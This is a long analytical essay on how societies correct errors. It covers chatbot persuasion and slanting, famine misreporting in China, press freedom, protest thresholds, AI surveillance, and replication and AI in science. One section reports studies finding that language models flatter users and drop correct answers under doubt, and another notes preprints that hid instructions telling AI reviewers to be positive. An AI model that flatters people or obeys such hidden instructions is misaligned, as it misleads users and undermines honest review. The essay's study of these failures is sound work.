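Persuasive text is now easy to produce, but getting people to read it is still hard. Suppose a campaign gets 1% of voters to talk with its chatbot, the chatbot moves each of them by ten points, and 40% of the effect lasts until election day. Average opinion then shifts by 0.04 points. Now suppose half of all voters already use some chatbot for homework, recipes and news, and its owner slants its political answers just enough to move each of them by one point that lasts until election day. Average opinion then shifts by half a point, about twelve times as much, and the owner doesn't have to attract an audience.

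So the greater danger comes from whoever controls a chatbot that people already use, as it did from whoever controlled the German transmitters. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Nobody has shown that a leading company has deliberately slanted its answers to win an election, and a company caught doing so would lose customers, who can easily switch. A government that controlled the only permitted chatbot would have less to fear from being caught, because users would have no permitted alternative.

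A slanted chatbot could also be harder to detect than a slanted broadcast. Hitler's opponents could hear what he said on the radio, even though they could not reply on it. Chatbot conversations are private, and users can get different answers. Researchers can send a model thousands of test questions and look for a pattern. This works well for a crude slant, but if a model leaves out one relevant fact in one answer in twenty, researchers might mistake the omissions for ordinary errors.

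### Whether rival persuaders cancel out

Some people are less worried because every side can use AI. The experiments showed that both candidates in an election can build chatbots, and if the chatbots are equally good and equally popular, voters should end up roughly where they started.

This can happen, but it takes more than equal skill. The same people also have to hear both sides, and in March 1933 the Nazis' opponents had plenty of orators but could not speak on the radio. Weatherall and colleagues describe their model as a tug of war between honest researchers and the propagandist, in which the two sides rarely cancel out exactly. Otherwise the slightly stronger side gains a little each round, and a long contest can leave the public almost certain of either the truth or the error.

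Even if opposing persuaders cancelled each other out exactly, the result would be bad for error correction, because people would keep their existing beliefs. The tobacco companies could keep people smoking without proving that cigarettes were safe, as long as smokers thought the experts disagreed.

Well-meaning people can produce the same effect. Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who reports one result from each side in every round. The policy makers then took longer to accept the better treatment, because the equal coverage hid from them that one side had far more results. From 1949 to 1987 American broadcasters had to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way, and the tobacco industry used that rule to demand airtime. A language model that gives two equal paragraphs to every dispute would mislead readers in the same way.

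Competition helps most when rivals answer each other's claims in front of the same audience. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, people whom a model had talked into a theory then talked with a second model, which told them they had been misled and refuted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. One participant in a later experiment went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and then down to 10%. Outside experiments, though, nobody sends a correction to everyone who hears a misleading claim, and people rarely know that they need one.

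AI could make such corrections easier to find. In Weatherall's model, policy makers go wrong because they have time to follow only a few researchers. A language model can read every trial on a subject in minutes, give more weight to the large ones, and detect when a pamphlet cites only trials whose results were misleading by chance. A voter who has heard one candidate's chatbot can ask another model for the best counterargument. These are strong defences against selective evidence, provided that the voter thinks to ask and that censored training data or the owner's instructions have not biased the second model in the same direction.

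Governments could try to make this more reliable by requiring every chatbot to argue only from accurate claims. The experiments suggest that such a rule would work quite well, although chatbots could still mislead people by choosing which true facts to present. But someone would have to decide which claims count as accurate, and if a ministry did, the next government would inherit that power.

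## Whether bad news reaches rulers

A government that silences its critics has to rely on its own officials to learn whether its policies work, and those officials have good reasons to report success. The people at the top may be the last to learn that a policy has failed, although only they can change it.

### How good news grows on the way up

Suppose some villages harvest 100 tonnes of grain, and the figure passes through five levels of government to the capital. If each level inflates the figure it receives by 10%, the rulers hear that the harvest was 161 tonnes. They decide to take 30% for the cities and order the villages to hand over 48 tonnes, which is almost half of the actual harvest.

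Reports can become badly distorted without anyone in this chain telling a big lie. Each official exaggerates a little because his superiors reward good results and he expects his rivals to do the same. An honest official looks like a failure beside them, and even more so if rulers suspect exaggeration and cut every figure by a third.

### China's famine of 1959 to 1961

In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China quickly and merge its farms into huge communes. Local officials competed to announce record crops, and the government claimed a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for that year. Its later statistics put the harvest at 200 million. Because grain seemed plentiful, planners moved peasants into industrial projects and reduced the area sown with grain. In 1959 the grain harvest per person fell by about 15%. The famine lasted three years and killed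 between 16.5 million and 45 million people, most of them in the countryside.

Jasper Becker's *Hungry Ghosts* (1996) gives figures for Guangshan county in Henan province. In 1959, officials there reported a harvest of about 239,000 tonnes, when the real one was about 88,000. They set the grain levy at 75,500 tonnes, which was about a third of the reported harvest but 85% of the real one.

When collectors could not find the grain, either the figures were false or the peasants were hiding food, and the second explanation was much safer to report. In early 1959 Zhao Ziyang, a party leader in Guangdong who later became prime minister, reported that villages there were hiding grain, and Mao endorsed his report. Hunger then looked like evidence of theft, and officials in many places beat peasants to make them reveal stores that did not exist.

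It is harder to say how many deaths the false reports caused. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, point out that the countryside as a whole still had enough food after the government took its share of the 1959 harvest. About 2,329 calories of grain per person per day remained. They estimate that 804 would have kept people alive and 1,871 would have been enough for heavy work and growing children. The official figures may be wrong, but the government would have had to take 73% of the harvest, three to four times the share it reported, to push the average below 804. So some places must have starved while others had food to spare.

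Meng and colleagues found that during the famine, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person, which was not true in other years. To check whether false harvest reports had created this pattern, they estimated production from weather, soil and other data that nobody was known to have manipulated, and found the same pattern.

They explain it by the government's quotas, which it fixed in advance, based on past harvests, and which took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose the government plans to leave every peasant 190 kg of grain a year, roughly the amount needed for heavy work, and to take the rest. It expects a fertile county to grow 500 kg per person and a poor county 250, so the fertile county owes 310 and the poor one 60. Then both harvests come in a quarter below expectations. The fertile county grows 375 kg, hands over 310 and keeps 65, less than the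 82 kg people need to survive. The poor county keeps about 127 kg, so its people go hungry but survive.

If the government in this example had learned the true harvests in time and kept to its plan, it would have taken 185 kg from the fertile county and nothing from the poor one. Nobody would have starved, but the cities would have received half as much grain. The government would therefore not have welcomed an accurate report, which would also have arrived late.

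Meng and colleagues estimate that inflexible quotas account for 32% to 43% of the deaths. Such quotas can cause deaths even if nobody lies, because news of a bad harvest cannot change them. But lies may also have contributed. The share of the harvest that the government took rose by about 24% in 1958 and by another 28% in 1959. Taking a fixed amount from a harvest 15% smaller raises the share by only about 18%, so the quotas must also have gone up. Possible reasons include exaggerated reports, export commitments, the government's preference for feeding cities, and ambitious provincial leaders.

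Fairly good evidence links officials' ambition to how much grain their provinces handed over during China's Great Leap Forward. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011), James Kung and Shuo Chen found that provinces run by alternate members of the party's Central Committee, who could still hope for promotion to full membership, handed over more grain than provinces run by full members. They estimate that radical policies of this kind explain about 16% of the famine deaths.

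The central government blamed bad weather and local leaders who had misled it. This account suits the people who set the quotas, and it leaves out that some accurate news reached Mao. In July 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter about the failures of the Leap, including the habit of exaggeration. Mao had copies distributed to the assembled leaders, denounced Peng and dismissed him. The party then acted against officials who shared Peng's doubts, and a few months later it collected the autumn grain. Deaths peaked in early 1960, and the government did not respond systematically until that summer. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending grain back to the countryside and importing more.

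### Sen on newspapers and elections

The economist Amartya Sen argues that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. A free press tells the government about hunger that its officials would hide, and elections and opposition parties give the government a reason to act on the news. Sen mainly contrasts China with India. India had a famine in Bengal in 1943, under British rule, that killed two to three million people. Since independence in 1947, it has had bad harvests but no famine on anything like that scale.

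Sen also sees the limits of this protection. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths every eight years or so outnumbered those in the Chinese famine. Mass starvation makes news and embarrasses ministers, but children being slightly underfed for years does not. For much of that period, China's government did more than India's about ordinary ill health, even though China had no free press.

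A comparison of two countries cannot separate the effect of newspapers from the effects of the countries' other differences. In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, Besley and Burgess (2002) compared India's sixteen major states, whose governments ran the relief programmes, from 1958 to 1992. They allowed for permanent differences between states and for changes common to all of them. A 1% rise in newspaper circulation was associated with 2.4% more public food distribution and 5.5% more spending on disaster relief. Richer states did not provide more help than poorer ones.

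Governments also responded more strongly to a drop in food production where newspaper circulation was higher. When production fell by 10%, a state with median circulation distributed 1% more food, and a state at the 75th percentile distributed 2.28% more. Only papers in regional languages made a detectable difference, and these cover local events more than papers in English and Hindi do. General progress, such as better schooling, would probably have raised circulation in every language, so it is less likely to explain the whole result.

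Readers trust party-owned papers less, so ownership helps predict circulation. Besley and Burgess repeated their analysis using only the differences in circulation that ownership predicted, and found larger effects. This test assumes that ownership has no other connection with how well a state is run, which is debatable. The study also measures food and money, not lives saved.

### The objection from Bihar

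Critics of Sen often cite the drought of 1966–67 in the Indian state of Bihar. The state's Congress government was reluctant to declare a famine before the elections of February 1967. Congress lost power, and the coalition that replaced it declared one in April. Officials counted a little over 2,000 deaths from starvation, and critics believe many more went unrecorded. India also depended on huge shipments of American wheat, which its own newspapers and elections could not have provided.

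Sen's defenders correctly reply that relief did arrive and that the death toll was tiny compared with China's, but the case still weakens his argument. An election gives a government a reason to relieve hunger, but also a reason to deny that it exists until after the vote. In this case the same election removed the government that had delayed. Sen's claim is also hard to refute if, whenever a democracy handles a crisis badly, the crisis is judged not quite a famine or the country not quite a functioning democracy.

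Bihar fits Besley and Burgess's results better than it fits Sen's slogan. It was one of the states with the lowest newspaper circulation, and many of its papers were in Hindi. Besley and Burgess's evidence supports the more modest claim that governments respond more when voters can read about local failures and can elect someone else.

### Why rulers misjudge their own people

Rulers also need to know what people think of them, which is harder to find out than the size of a harvest. People who fear punishment may praise a government they detest, an extreme case of what Kuran calls preference falsification.

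Falsification makes protest hard to predict, as in this example adapted from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978). Ten people dislike their government. The first will protest even if nobody else does, the second once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs to see nine. The first person's protest brings out the second, and soon all ten are in the street. But if the second person were slightly more cautious and waited for two others, like the third, the first would protest alone.

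The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. In a secret ballot, all ten people in either group would vote against the government. So even a ruler who knew everyone's private opinion could not tell whether he faced one protester or ten. He would need to know how each person would react to the others, and people may not know that about themselves.

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) explains where the thresholds come from. In his model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for what they say in public against the discomfort of betraying their own beliefs. They ignore the benefits of a new regime, because one person's choice will hardly affect whether it comes. As the opposition grows, joining it becomes safer. Those who hate the government most join early, and its sincere supporters resist joining the longest.

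This would explain why revolutions surprise even the people with the most to lose. In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, sixteen months before he fled. In December 1978, aides to Ayatollah Khomeini, the Shah's chief opponent, were still looking for a country that would take the ayatollah in when his French visa ran out. Two days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the Tsarina dismissed the general strike in the capital as a "hooligan movement" whose participants would have stayed indoors in cold weather.

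### East Germany in 1989

In June 1953 about 500,000 East Germans joined a revolt that was violently suppressed. The next mass demonstration was on 25 September 1989, when several thousand people marched in Leipzig. The marches continued every Monday for thirteen weeks. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November (Lohmann 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*), three days before the Berlin Wall opened.

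East Germany's leaders had plenty of information. Their secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and more informants than that in a country of 16 million. On 31 August 1989 its head, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether another uprising like the one in 1953 was about to break out. A colonel assured him that it would not happen, because the Stasi was there to prevent it.

The public had not expected it either. A few months later, Kuran had a question added to a survey of East Germans. Only 5% said that a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise (Kuran, 1991, *Now out of Never*). Other communist governments had studied opinion in secret. Czechoslovakia's polling bulletin carried a warning to researchers that it was "not even for your friends and acquaintances". Publishing the results might have shown people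 how many others agreed with them, so the government had to keep its findings secret.

The Leipzig crowds grew as if people's thresholds for joining were being reached one after another, but other explanations also fit. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made clear that his troops would not rescue East Germany's rulers, so protest became safer for everyone at once. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp thinks protesters overestimated their chances of making a difference. He and his colleagues surveyed 1,300 Leipzigers in late 1990, and a large share said they had believed their own actions mattered. Lohmann objects that people asked after a successful revolution are bound to remember it that way.

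She also shows that people can protest without any such illusion. In her example, the government falls if at least three of ten people protest. Each person gains one unit if it falls, and loses between zero and one unit by protesting, an amount only that person knows. People protest if their chance of making the difference is greater than their loss. The same ten people can behave differently depending only on what they expect of each other. If everyone expects the others to stay at home, nobody protests. If they expect each other to protest with a probability of about 28%, each of them does so with that probability, and the government falls about 57% of the time.

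Kuran's theory is hard to test because nobody can observe a person's threshold until that person acts. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* describes a computer model that reproduces the real pattern of rare but sweeping upheavals, after some refinements to the theory. Reproducing a pattern is weaker evidence than predicting an event, and the theory implies that predictions will often fail.

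### Censors who spare useful complaints

Some governments try to hear complaints without letting people organize. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts tested this in China for *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014). They posted on about a hundred Chinese websites and recorded which posts the censors blocked or removed. Posts about protests and other collective action were much more likely to be censored, even when they supported the government. Criticism of officials and policies was no more likely to be censored than praise.

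A ruler can use such criticism to find out which mayors take bribes. It also makes his officials more careful, since any citizen might report them. The censors delete news of gatherings, so people can't see how many others are ready to protest. In the example with ten people, the second protester never hears about the first.

In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin model a dictator who tolerates some free media because he needs a check on his bureaucrats, even though the same media help his opponents. If he has oil, he can pay for his regime without an efficient bureaucracy, so he needs reporters less. As the model predicts, Egorov, Guriev and Sonin found that the media were less free in oil-rich countries, especially under undemocratic governments.

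AI could have the same effect as oil in this model. If software can find corrupt mayors, falling harvests and angry towns, a ruler loses one of his few selfish reasons to tolerate journalists. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu tested this kind of detection in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (2017), using 13.2 billion posts from the Chinese site Weibo. They could predict most of the protests and strikes they studied a day in advance, and corruption charges against particular officials a year in advance. But these predictions relied on posts by people who still felt free enough to complain in public.

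### What machines can report

Automated measurement works best on things that don't depend on anyone's opinion. For years Chinese cities measured their own air pollution, and the central government judged city officials partly on the results. Then it installed monitors that sent it the readings directly. According to *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu, 2022), reported levels of airborne dust immediately rose by 35%, although the air had not become dirtier.

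Similarly, software can now estimate harvests from satellite images, much as Meng and colleagues reconstructed the harvests of the famine years from weather and soil. A language model could also read the accounts of every village, which no ministry had enough clerks to do in 1959. The capital would then no longer depend on a figure that five offices had each raised by 10%. If only the villages exaggerated, a harvest of 100 tonnes would be reported to the capital as 110 tonnes instead of 161.

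Officials adapt, however. In 2016 police in Xi'an arrested environmental officials who had stuffed cotton gauze into the air monitors. Many other facts enter a computer only if somebody types them in. After hiding the SARS epidemic in 2003, China built a network through which hospitals could report infections straight to Beijing. This bypassed provincial officials, but a frightened hospital director could still keep cases out of the network. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local health officials kept doctors from entering the first cases, as The New York Times reported the following March.

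### Data from frightened people

Opinions are much harder to measure. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI may worsen autocrats' misjudgments, because it learns from data that repression has distorted.

Suppose 40% of the population opposes a new policy, and half of those people complain about it online. A system that analyses every post counts 20% of the population as opposed. The police then arrest some critics, and the share of opponents who complain falls to a quarter. The system now counts 10% as opposed, so opposition appears to have halved, although nobody has changed their mind. If the government treats this as a success, it arrests more people and measured opposition falls again.

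More posts would not correct this error, because they would come from the same frightened population. Private messages would help only while people believed they were private. Purchases, journeys and electricity use are harder to fake, but they reveal little about what someone would do if a crowd formed outside. However, a government can stop its opponents without understanding them.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

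In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of unrest in Chinese prefectures with local governments' purchasing records. In the quarter after unrest, police and other security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras. The result held when the researchers counted only unrest predictable from the weather combined with unrest elsewhere in China that day, so local officials' prior plans are unlikely to explain the purchases.

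To find out whether the technology worked, the researchers looked at unrest during weather that usually makes it more likely. Prefectures that already owned more of the technology had less unrest in such weather. An increase of one standard deviation in a prefecture's stock, a large but not extreme difference, cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and cameras cut it by about half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI that other government departments had bought made no difference either, which suggests that the result isn't just due to some prefectures being richer or better run.

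Prefectures did not acquire AI at random, and the main estimate for AI without cameras is only marginally significant in the simplest version of the analysis. The count of unrest also comes from news reports, which local censors may influence. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which reduces this concern because censors probably treat the three differently. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

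Thresholds may explain how a modest technology can have a large effect. If cameras can identify the first few people in a square, those people have more to fear. If they stay home, so will the thousands who would have followed them. In the example with ten people, the police only have to make the second person slightly more cautious to keep the others from joining.

For error correction, using facial recognition to police protests is close to the opposite of a free press. When workers protest over unpaid wages, officials in the capital can learn that a factory or a mayor is cheating people. Facial recognition lets the police identify who was there. If this prevents the next protest, officials may hear less about the wages than before and assume that the workers have been paid.

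### Advisers that flatter

Rulers may also ask AI for advice directly. Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. A model may therefore agree with a ruler who is wrong, even though, unlike a minister, it has no career to protect and no family for the police to threaten.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tested five AI assistants and found that they often abandoned a correct answer when the user merely doubted it. The people whose ratings trained such models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions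 about 50% more often than people did. Participants trusted the flattering answers more and were more willing to use the model again.

These models are at least a year old, and developers have since worked on the problem, so the figures may overstate how much current models flatter. Developers still have an incentive to build models that flatter users, and it is stronger when the user is a ruler. A company that depends on a ruler's approval can retrain its model until he likes the answers. When asked about past public health failures, DeepSeek advised dwelling on China's "positive achievements", which may be an early example.

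A ruler can reduce flattery from AI models fairly easily, but only if he wants the truth. He can ask for the strongest case against his plan, hide which plan is his, or put the same question to models from several companies. Peng Dehuai's successors could hardly have risked answering such a request from Mao honestly, whereas nobody's career is at risk when a ruler asks a model.

### Errors that serve the ruler

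Rulers want to correct some errors and keep others. Beijing gained nothing from false air readings in Xi'an, so better monitors led to better information and probably to better policy. It would also gain from knowing about failed harvests, collapsing bridges and local epidemics. AI could save a great many lives by helping to correct errors like these, even under a government that nobody can remove. If the Chinese leadership had received a reliable estimate of the 1959 harvest before it collected the grain, it might have cut the quotas. Mao could not easily have treated a satellite image as an attack by a rival, the way he treated Peng's letter.

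Other errors benefit the people in charge. The Great Leap was Mao's policy, and admitting its failure would have strengthened his critics. A governor may know that a state monopoly is ruining farmers and keep it because his relatives own it. A more accurate report would not help those farmers, and might help him find the ones who complain.

A free press helps correct both the errors a ruler doesn't know about and those he would rather not fix, because he and the public read the same reports. When a newspaper reports a failed harvest, the public knows that the ruler has been told. In Sen's argument, newspapers give a government the information it needs to act, and elections give it the motive. An AI system that reports only to the ruler can supply the information but not the motive. It may even weaken the motive, because a government that fixes smog and potholes gives people fewer reasons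 to demand elections, while its most self-serving mistakes go uncorrected.

The same systems would help the public more if governments published the findings. China's new air monitors posted their readings online, and people in the affected cities searched more often for face masks and air filters. The central government could safely publish the readings because most of the blame fell on city officials. It has less reason to publish a map of the towns most hostile to its rule, even though the people there would be most interested in it.

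## How claims are checked

Criticism corrects little unless people can check who is right. Without a check, the people who judge an objection rely on the speaker's rank or reputation. In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing put an air monitor on its roof and began publishing the readings. Many residents already suspected that the city's official figures understated the pollution, but until then they had no independent readings to compare them with.

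Somebody also has to be willing to do the checking. Suppose one published claim in twenty contains a serious error, and a proper check takes 40 hours. Finding one error then takes 800 hours on average, and the checker gains little, since everyone else benefits from the correction as much as she does. If a check takes one hour, finding an error takes 20 hours on average, which a curious reader might spend over a few weekends.

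### Errata, witnesses and journals

When a scribe corrected a mistake in one manuscript, other scribes went on copying the mistake from other copies. Printing gave hundreds of readers the same page, so a reader could write to the printer about an error in a particular line, and the printer could list it in the errata or fix it in the next edition. The mapmaker Abraham Ortelius asked readers of his 1570 atlas for corrections and used them in later editions. Elizabeth Eisenstein relies on such cases in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), Adrian Johns objects that early printing was much less uniform than this, because printers made corrections partway through a run and pirates reprinted books carelessly. Printing could also multiply a mistake. In 1631 the royal printers left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery, and a court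 fined them £300.

Errata deal with mistakes that people can find by reading, but many claims about nature have to be tested by experiment. The Royal Society, founded in London in 1660, took the motto *Nullius in verba*, roughly "take nobody's word for it". In July 1661 its members took only minutes to test a centuries-old belief that a spider could not cross a ring of powdered unicorn's horn. They put a spider inside such a ring, and it ran straight out.

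Most of the Society's experiments were harder to repeat. Robert Boyle's air pump was expensive and leaky, and Europe had only a handful in the 1660s. In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer describe how Boyle made up for this by performing experiments in front of witnesses and publishing long accounts, with engravings of the equipment and reports of failed trials, so that readers could judge almost as if they had been in the room. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens built his own pump and found that a column of water stayed up in it when, by Boyle's account, it should have fallen. The English doubted him until 1663, when he came to London and reproduced the effect with a pump there. Shapin and Schaffer found nobody in that decade who built a working pump from written instructions alone.

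The philosopher Thomas Hobbes objected that the witnesses were a private club that chose its own members. He had a point, since the Society never admitted him, and it gave a gentleman's word more weight than that of the servants who worked the pump. Readers therefore still had to rely on the witnesses' reputation, but only for the much narrower question of whether the water had fallen, and they could argue for themselves about the cause.

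In 1665 the Society's secretary, Henry Oldenburg, launched the *Philosophical Transactions*, one of the first scientific journals. It brought claims and methods to people who would never attend a meeting, and it printed objections and replies. Review by outside experts before publication became routine much later, and *Nature* did not require it until 1973.

### Replication in psychology

A journal can publish a method that no one ever tries again. For decades psychologists rarely repeated each other's experiments, partly because editors tended to reject repeats for not being new. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration reported on 270 researchers' repeats of 100 studies from three leading journals. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the repeats, and the repeats' average effect was about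 half as large.

Numbers like these can arise without fraud. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 ideas, and 100 are right. Their samples are small, so they detect only half of the real effects, which gives 50 correct findings. The usual statistical standard lets 5% of the 900 wrong ideas pass by chance, which gives 45 false findings. If journals publish the 95 successes and ignore the 905 failures, almost half of the published findings are false, and readers can't tell which.

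Daniel Gilbert, Gary King and two colleagues objected in 2016 that some of the repeats differed too much from the originals. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the repeat asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon. The objection was reasonable, but such differences probably explain little of the result. In *Many Labs 5* (2020), Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated ten of the disputed studies again, with larger samples and methods that experts had reviewed beforehand. Only two gave significant results.

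A larger project has since found a similar problem across the social sciences. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers replicated, both overall and in psychology. That is higher than the earlier 36%, but the two projects sampled different journals and years, so the difference does not show that psychology had improved.

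A failed repeat does not prove the original wrong. The second study may have missed a real effect by chance, or the effect may depend on some detail that nobody noticed. López-Nicolás (2026) calculates in *Evaluation of replication success* that one original study and one repeat of typical size often contain too little information to show whether the original was right. Checking the analysis also takes judgment. *Same Data, Divergent Results*, on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), describes a project in which more than 450 researchers reanalysed the data behind 100 papers. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, but got closely matching numbers only 34% of the time.

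Psychologists have fixed some of these problems. Many now register their hypothesis and analysis before collecting data, so they cannot quietly drop a test that fails. Some journals accept a paper based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found that 44% of such papers confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary ones. Researchers may choose this format for ideas they already doubt, which would explain part of the gap. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* examined 240,355 articles from 2004 to 2024 and found that the typical study now reports markedly stronger statistical evidence in every branch of psychology.

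The repair is incomplete. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to recalculate the results of 64 recent articles in a leading journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28% when they started from the raw data, because authors often had not recorded how they cleaned it.

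Funding for replication is also still a problem. Brian Nosek, who led the 2015 project, said its volunteers would get "little individual credit", according to the British Psychological Society. No national funder offered grants for replication until the Dutch Research Council did so ten years ago, according to *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026).

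### When claims arrive faster than checks

Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours a month to check ten papers, five of them seriously flawed. She spends four hours on each paper. If a paper has a flaw that she hasn't found yet, each hour gives her a one-in-three chance of finding it. She misses about a fifth of the flaws, so she passes five sound papers and about one flawed one.

If submissions double and their quality stays the same, she has two hours for each paper and misses 44% of the flaws. She then passes ten sound papers and between four and five flawed ones, so the share of flawed papers among those she passes rises from 17% to 31%. If eight of the ten extra papers are flawed, that share rises to 45%.

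She could keep her standards by reading only ten of the twenty, but then about half of the sound papers would go unread, and she would be tempted to choose by the authors' names. A tool that doubled her speed would bring the share back down to 17%, but two flawed papers a month would still get through instead of one.

### What AI does to the cost of making a claim

Early figures suggest that AI is increasing submissions, though it alone has not doubled them. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before review, for signs of AI writing. After an author's first such paper, output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the archive, compared with similar authors who showed no signs of using AI. The gain was largest, up to 89%, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, probably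 because they had lost the most time to writing in English. This helps error correction by letting more people join the argument.

Reviewers used to get a hint of a paper's quality from its prose. Papers written without AI were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if their writing was more complex, but the relation reversed for papers written with AI. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will turn to authors' pedigree and institutions instead, which would be a step back from *Nullius in verba* ("take nobody's word for it").

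They do not claim to have shown cause and effect. They ran their detector only on abstracts, and a scientist may start using AI just when she has several papers to finish. The data end in June 2024, so the effect of current models is probably larger.

AI also writes reviews. Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, estimated that AI had written 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints in which authors had hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive. But AI can help a reviewer who still reads the paper. In a randomized trial at the previous ICLR meeting, some reviewers received AI-generated comments on vague or mistaken criticisms in their drafts, and 27% of those reviewers revised their reviews.

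Models are weaker judges of whether an idea is any good. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists, although a small model trained on their ratings did much better. The study also found, across 39 million papers, that claims of no effect became much rarer after the release of ChatGPT. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. If it did, the effect is harmful, because corrections often begin when researchers look for an effect and report that they found none.

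### Forged evidence

In a 2016 study, Elisabeth Bik, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang examined the images in 20,621 biomedical papers by eye. They found suspicious duplicates in 3.8% of the papers, and judged that at least half of these looked deliberate. They could detect such forgeries because the forgers had reused real images, which someone using an AI image generator doesn't need to do.

Careless fakes are still easy to spot, if anyone looks. beSpacific's *LLMs' impact on science* mentions a published figure that had gone through peer review with labels such as "runctitional" and "frymblal". Careful fakes are harder to detect. In a 2024 test, Jan Hartung and colleagues found that people with experience of microscope images of tissue could tell real ones from generated ones only about 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and image generators have improved since.

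Forgery also helps people deny real evidence. In August 2024 Donald Trump said that a photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was an AI fake, though thousands of people had been there. The lawyers Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of such denials the *liar's dividend*. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested such denials on more than 15,000 Americans in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments date from 2020 to 2022, when convincing fake video was rare, so video may no longer protect against these denials.

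If a picture no longer proves much by itself, people need to know who took it and who else was there, as Boyle's readers did. Cameras can now add a digital signature that shows whether anyone has altered a file, and journals can ask for raw data. Institutions can use such checks more easily than a witness whose phone doesn't sign its pictures.

### Software that finds errors

AI reduces the effort needed for some checks far more than it reduces the effort needed for writing. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the calculations behind 4,452 articles in five leading economics journals. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. By comparison, 67 human teams needed two years to recheck 64 psychology articles, though they also examined things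 the model did not.

The 3,460 figure is less serious than it sounds, because an article can contain hundreds of numbers and even a wrong digit in an appendix counts as a discrepancy. The model also dropped single observations from the data of 1,908 articles to test how fragile the results were. In about half of these articles, removing one observation changed at least one estimate by more than 100%. Such a change can be alarming, but it can also mean that the original estimate was close to zero.

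False alarms also limit such tools. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), Federico Bianchi and colleagues used a system based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in papers on AI, such as errors in formulas. Human experts examined 316 of its reports and confirmed 263, or 83%. That rate is good enough for a reader, but it may not be for an author who has to answer every report. An editor still has to decide whether to print a correction.

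Rerunning a calculation also cannot show that the data are genuine or that the effect would appear in new data. Many of the psychology findings that failed to replicate in 2015 would have passed a check of their arithmetic.

### Computer-checked proof

In mathematics, a check can settle whether a claim is true. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. At an hour a page, one person would take more than seven working years to read the proof, and many of the people who understood it best have retired or died.

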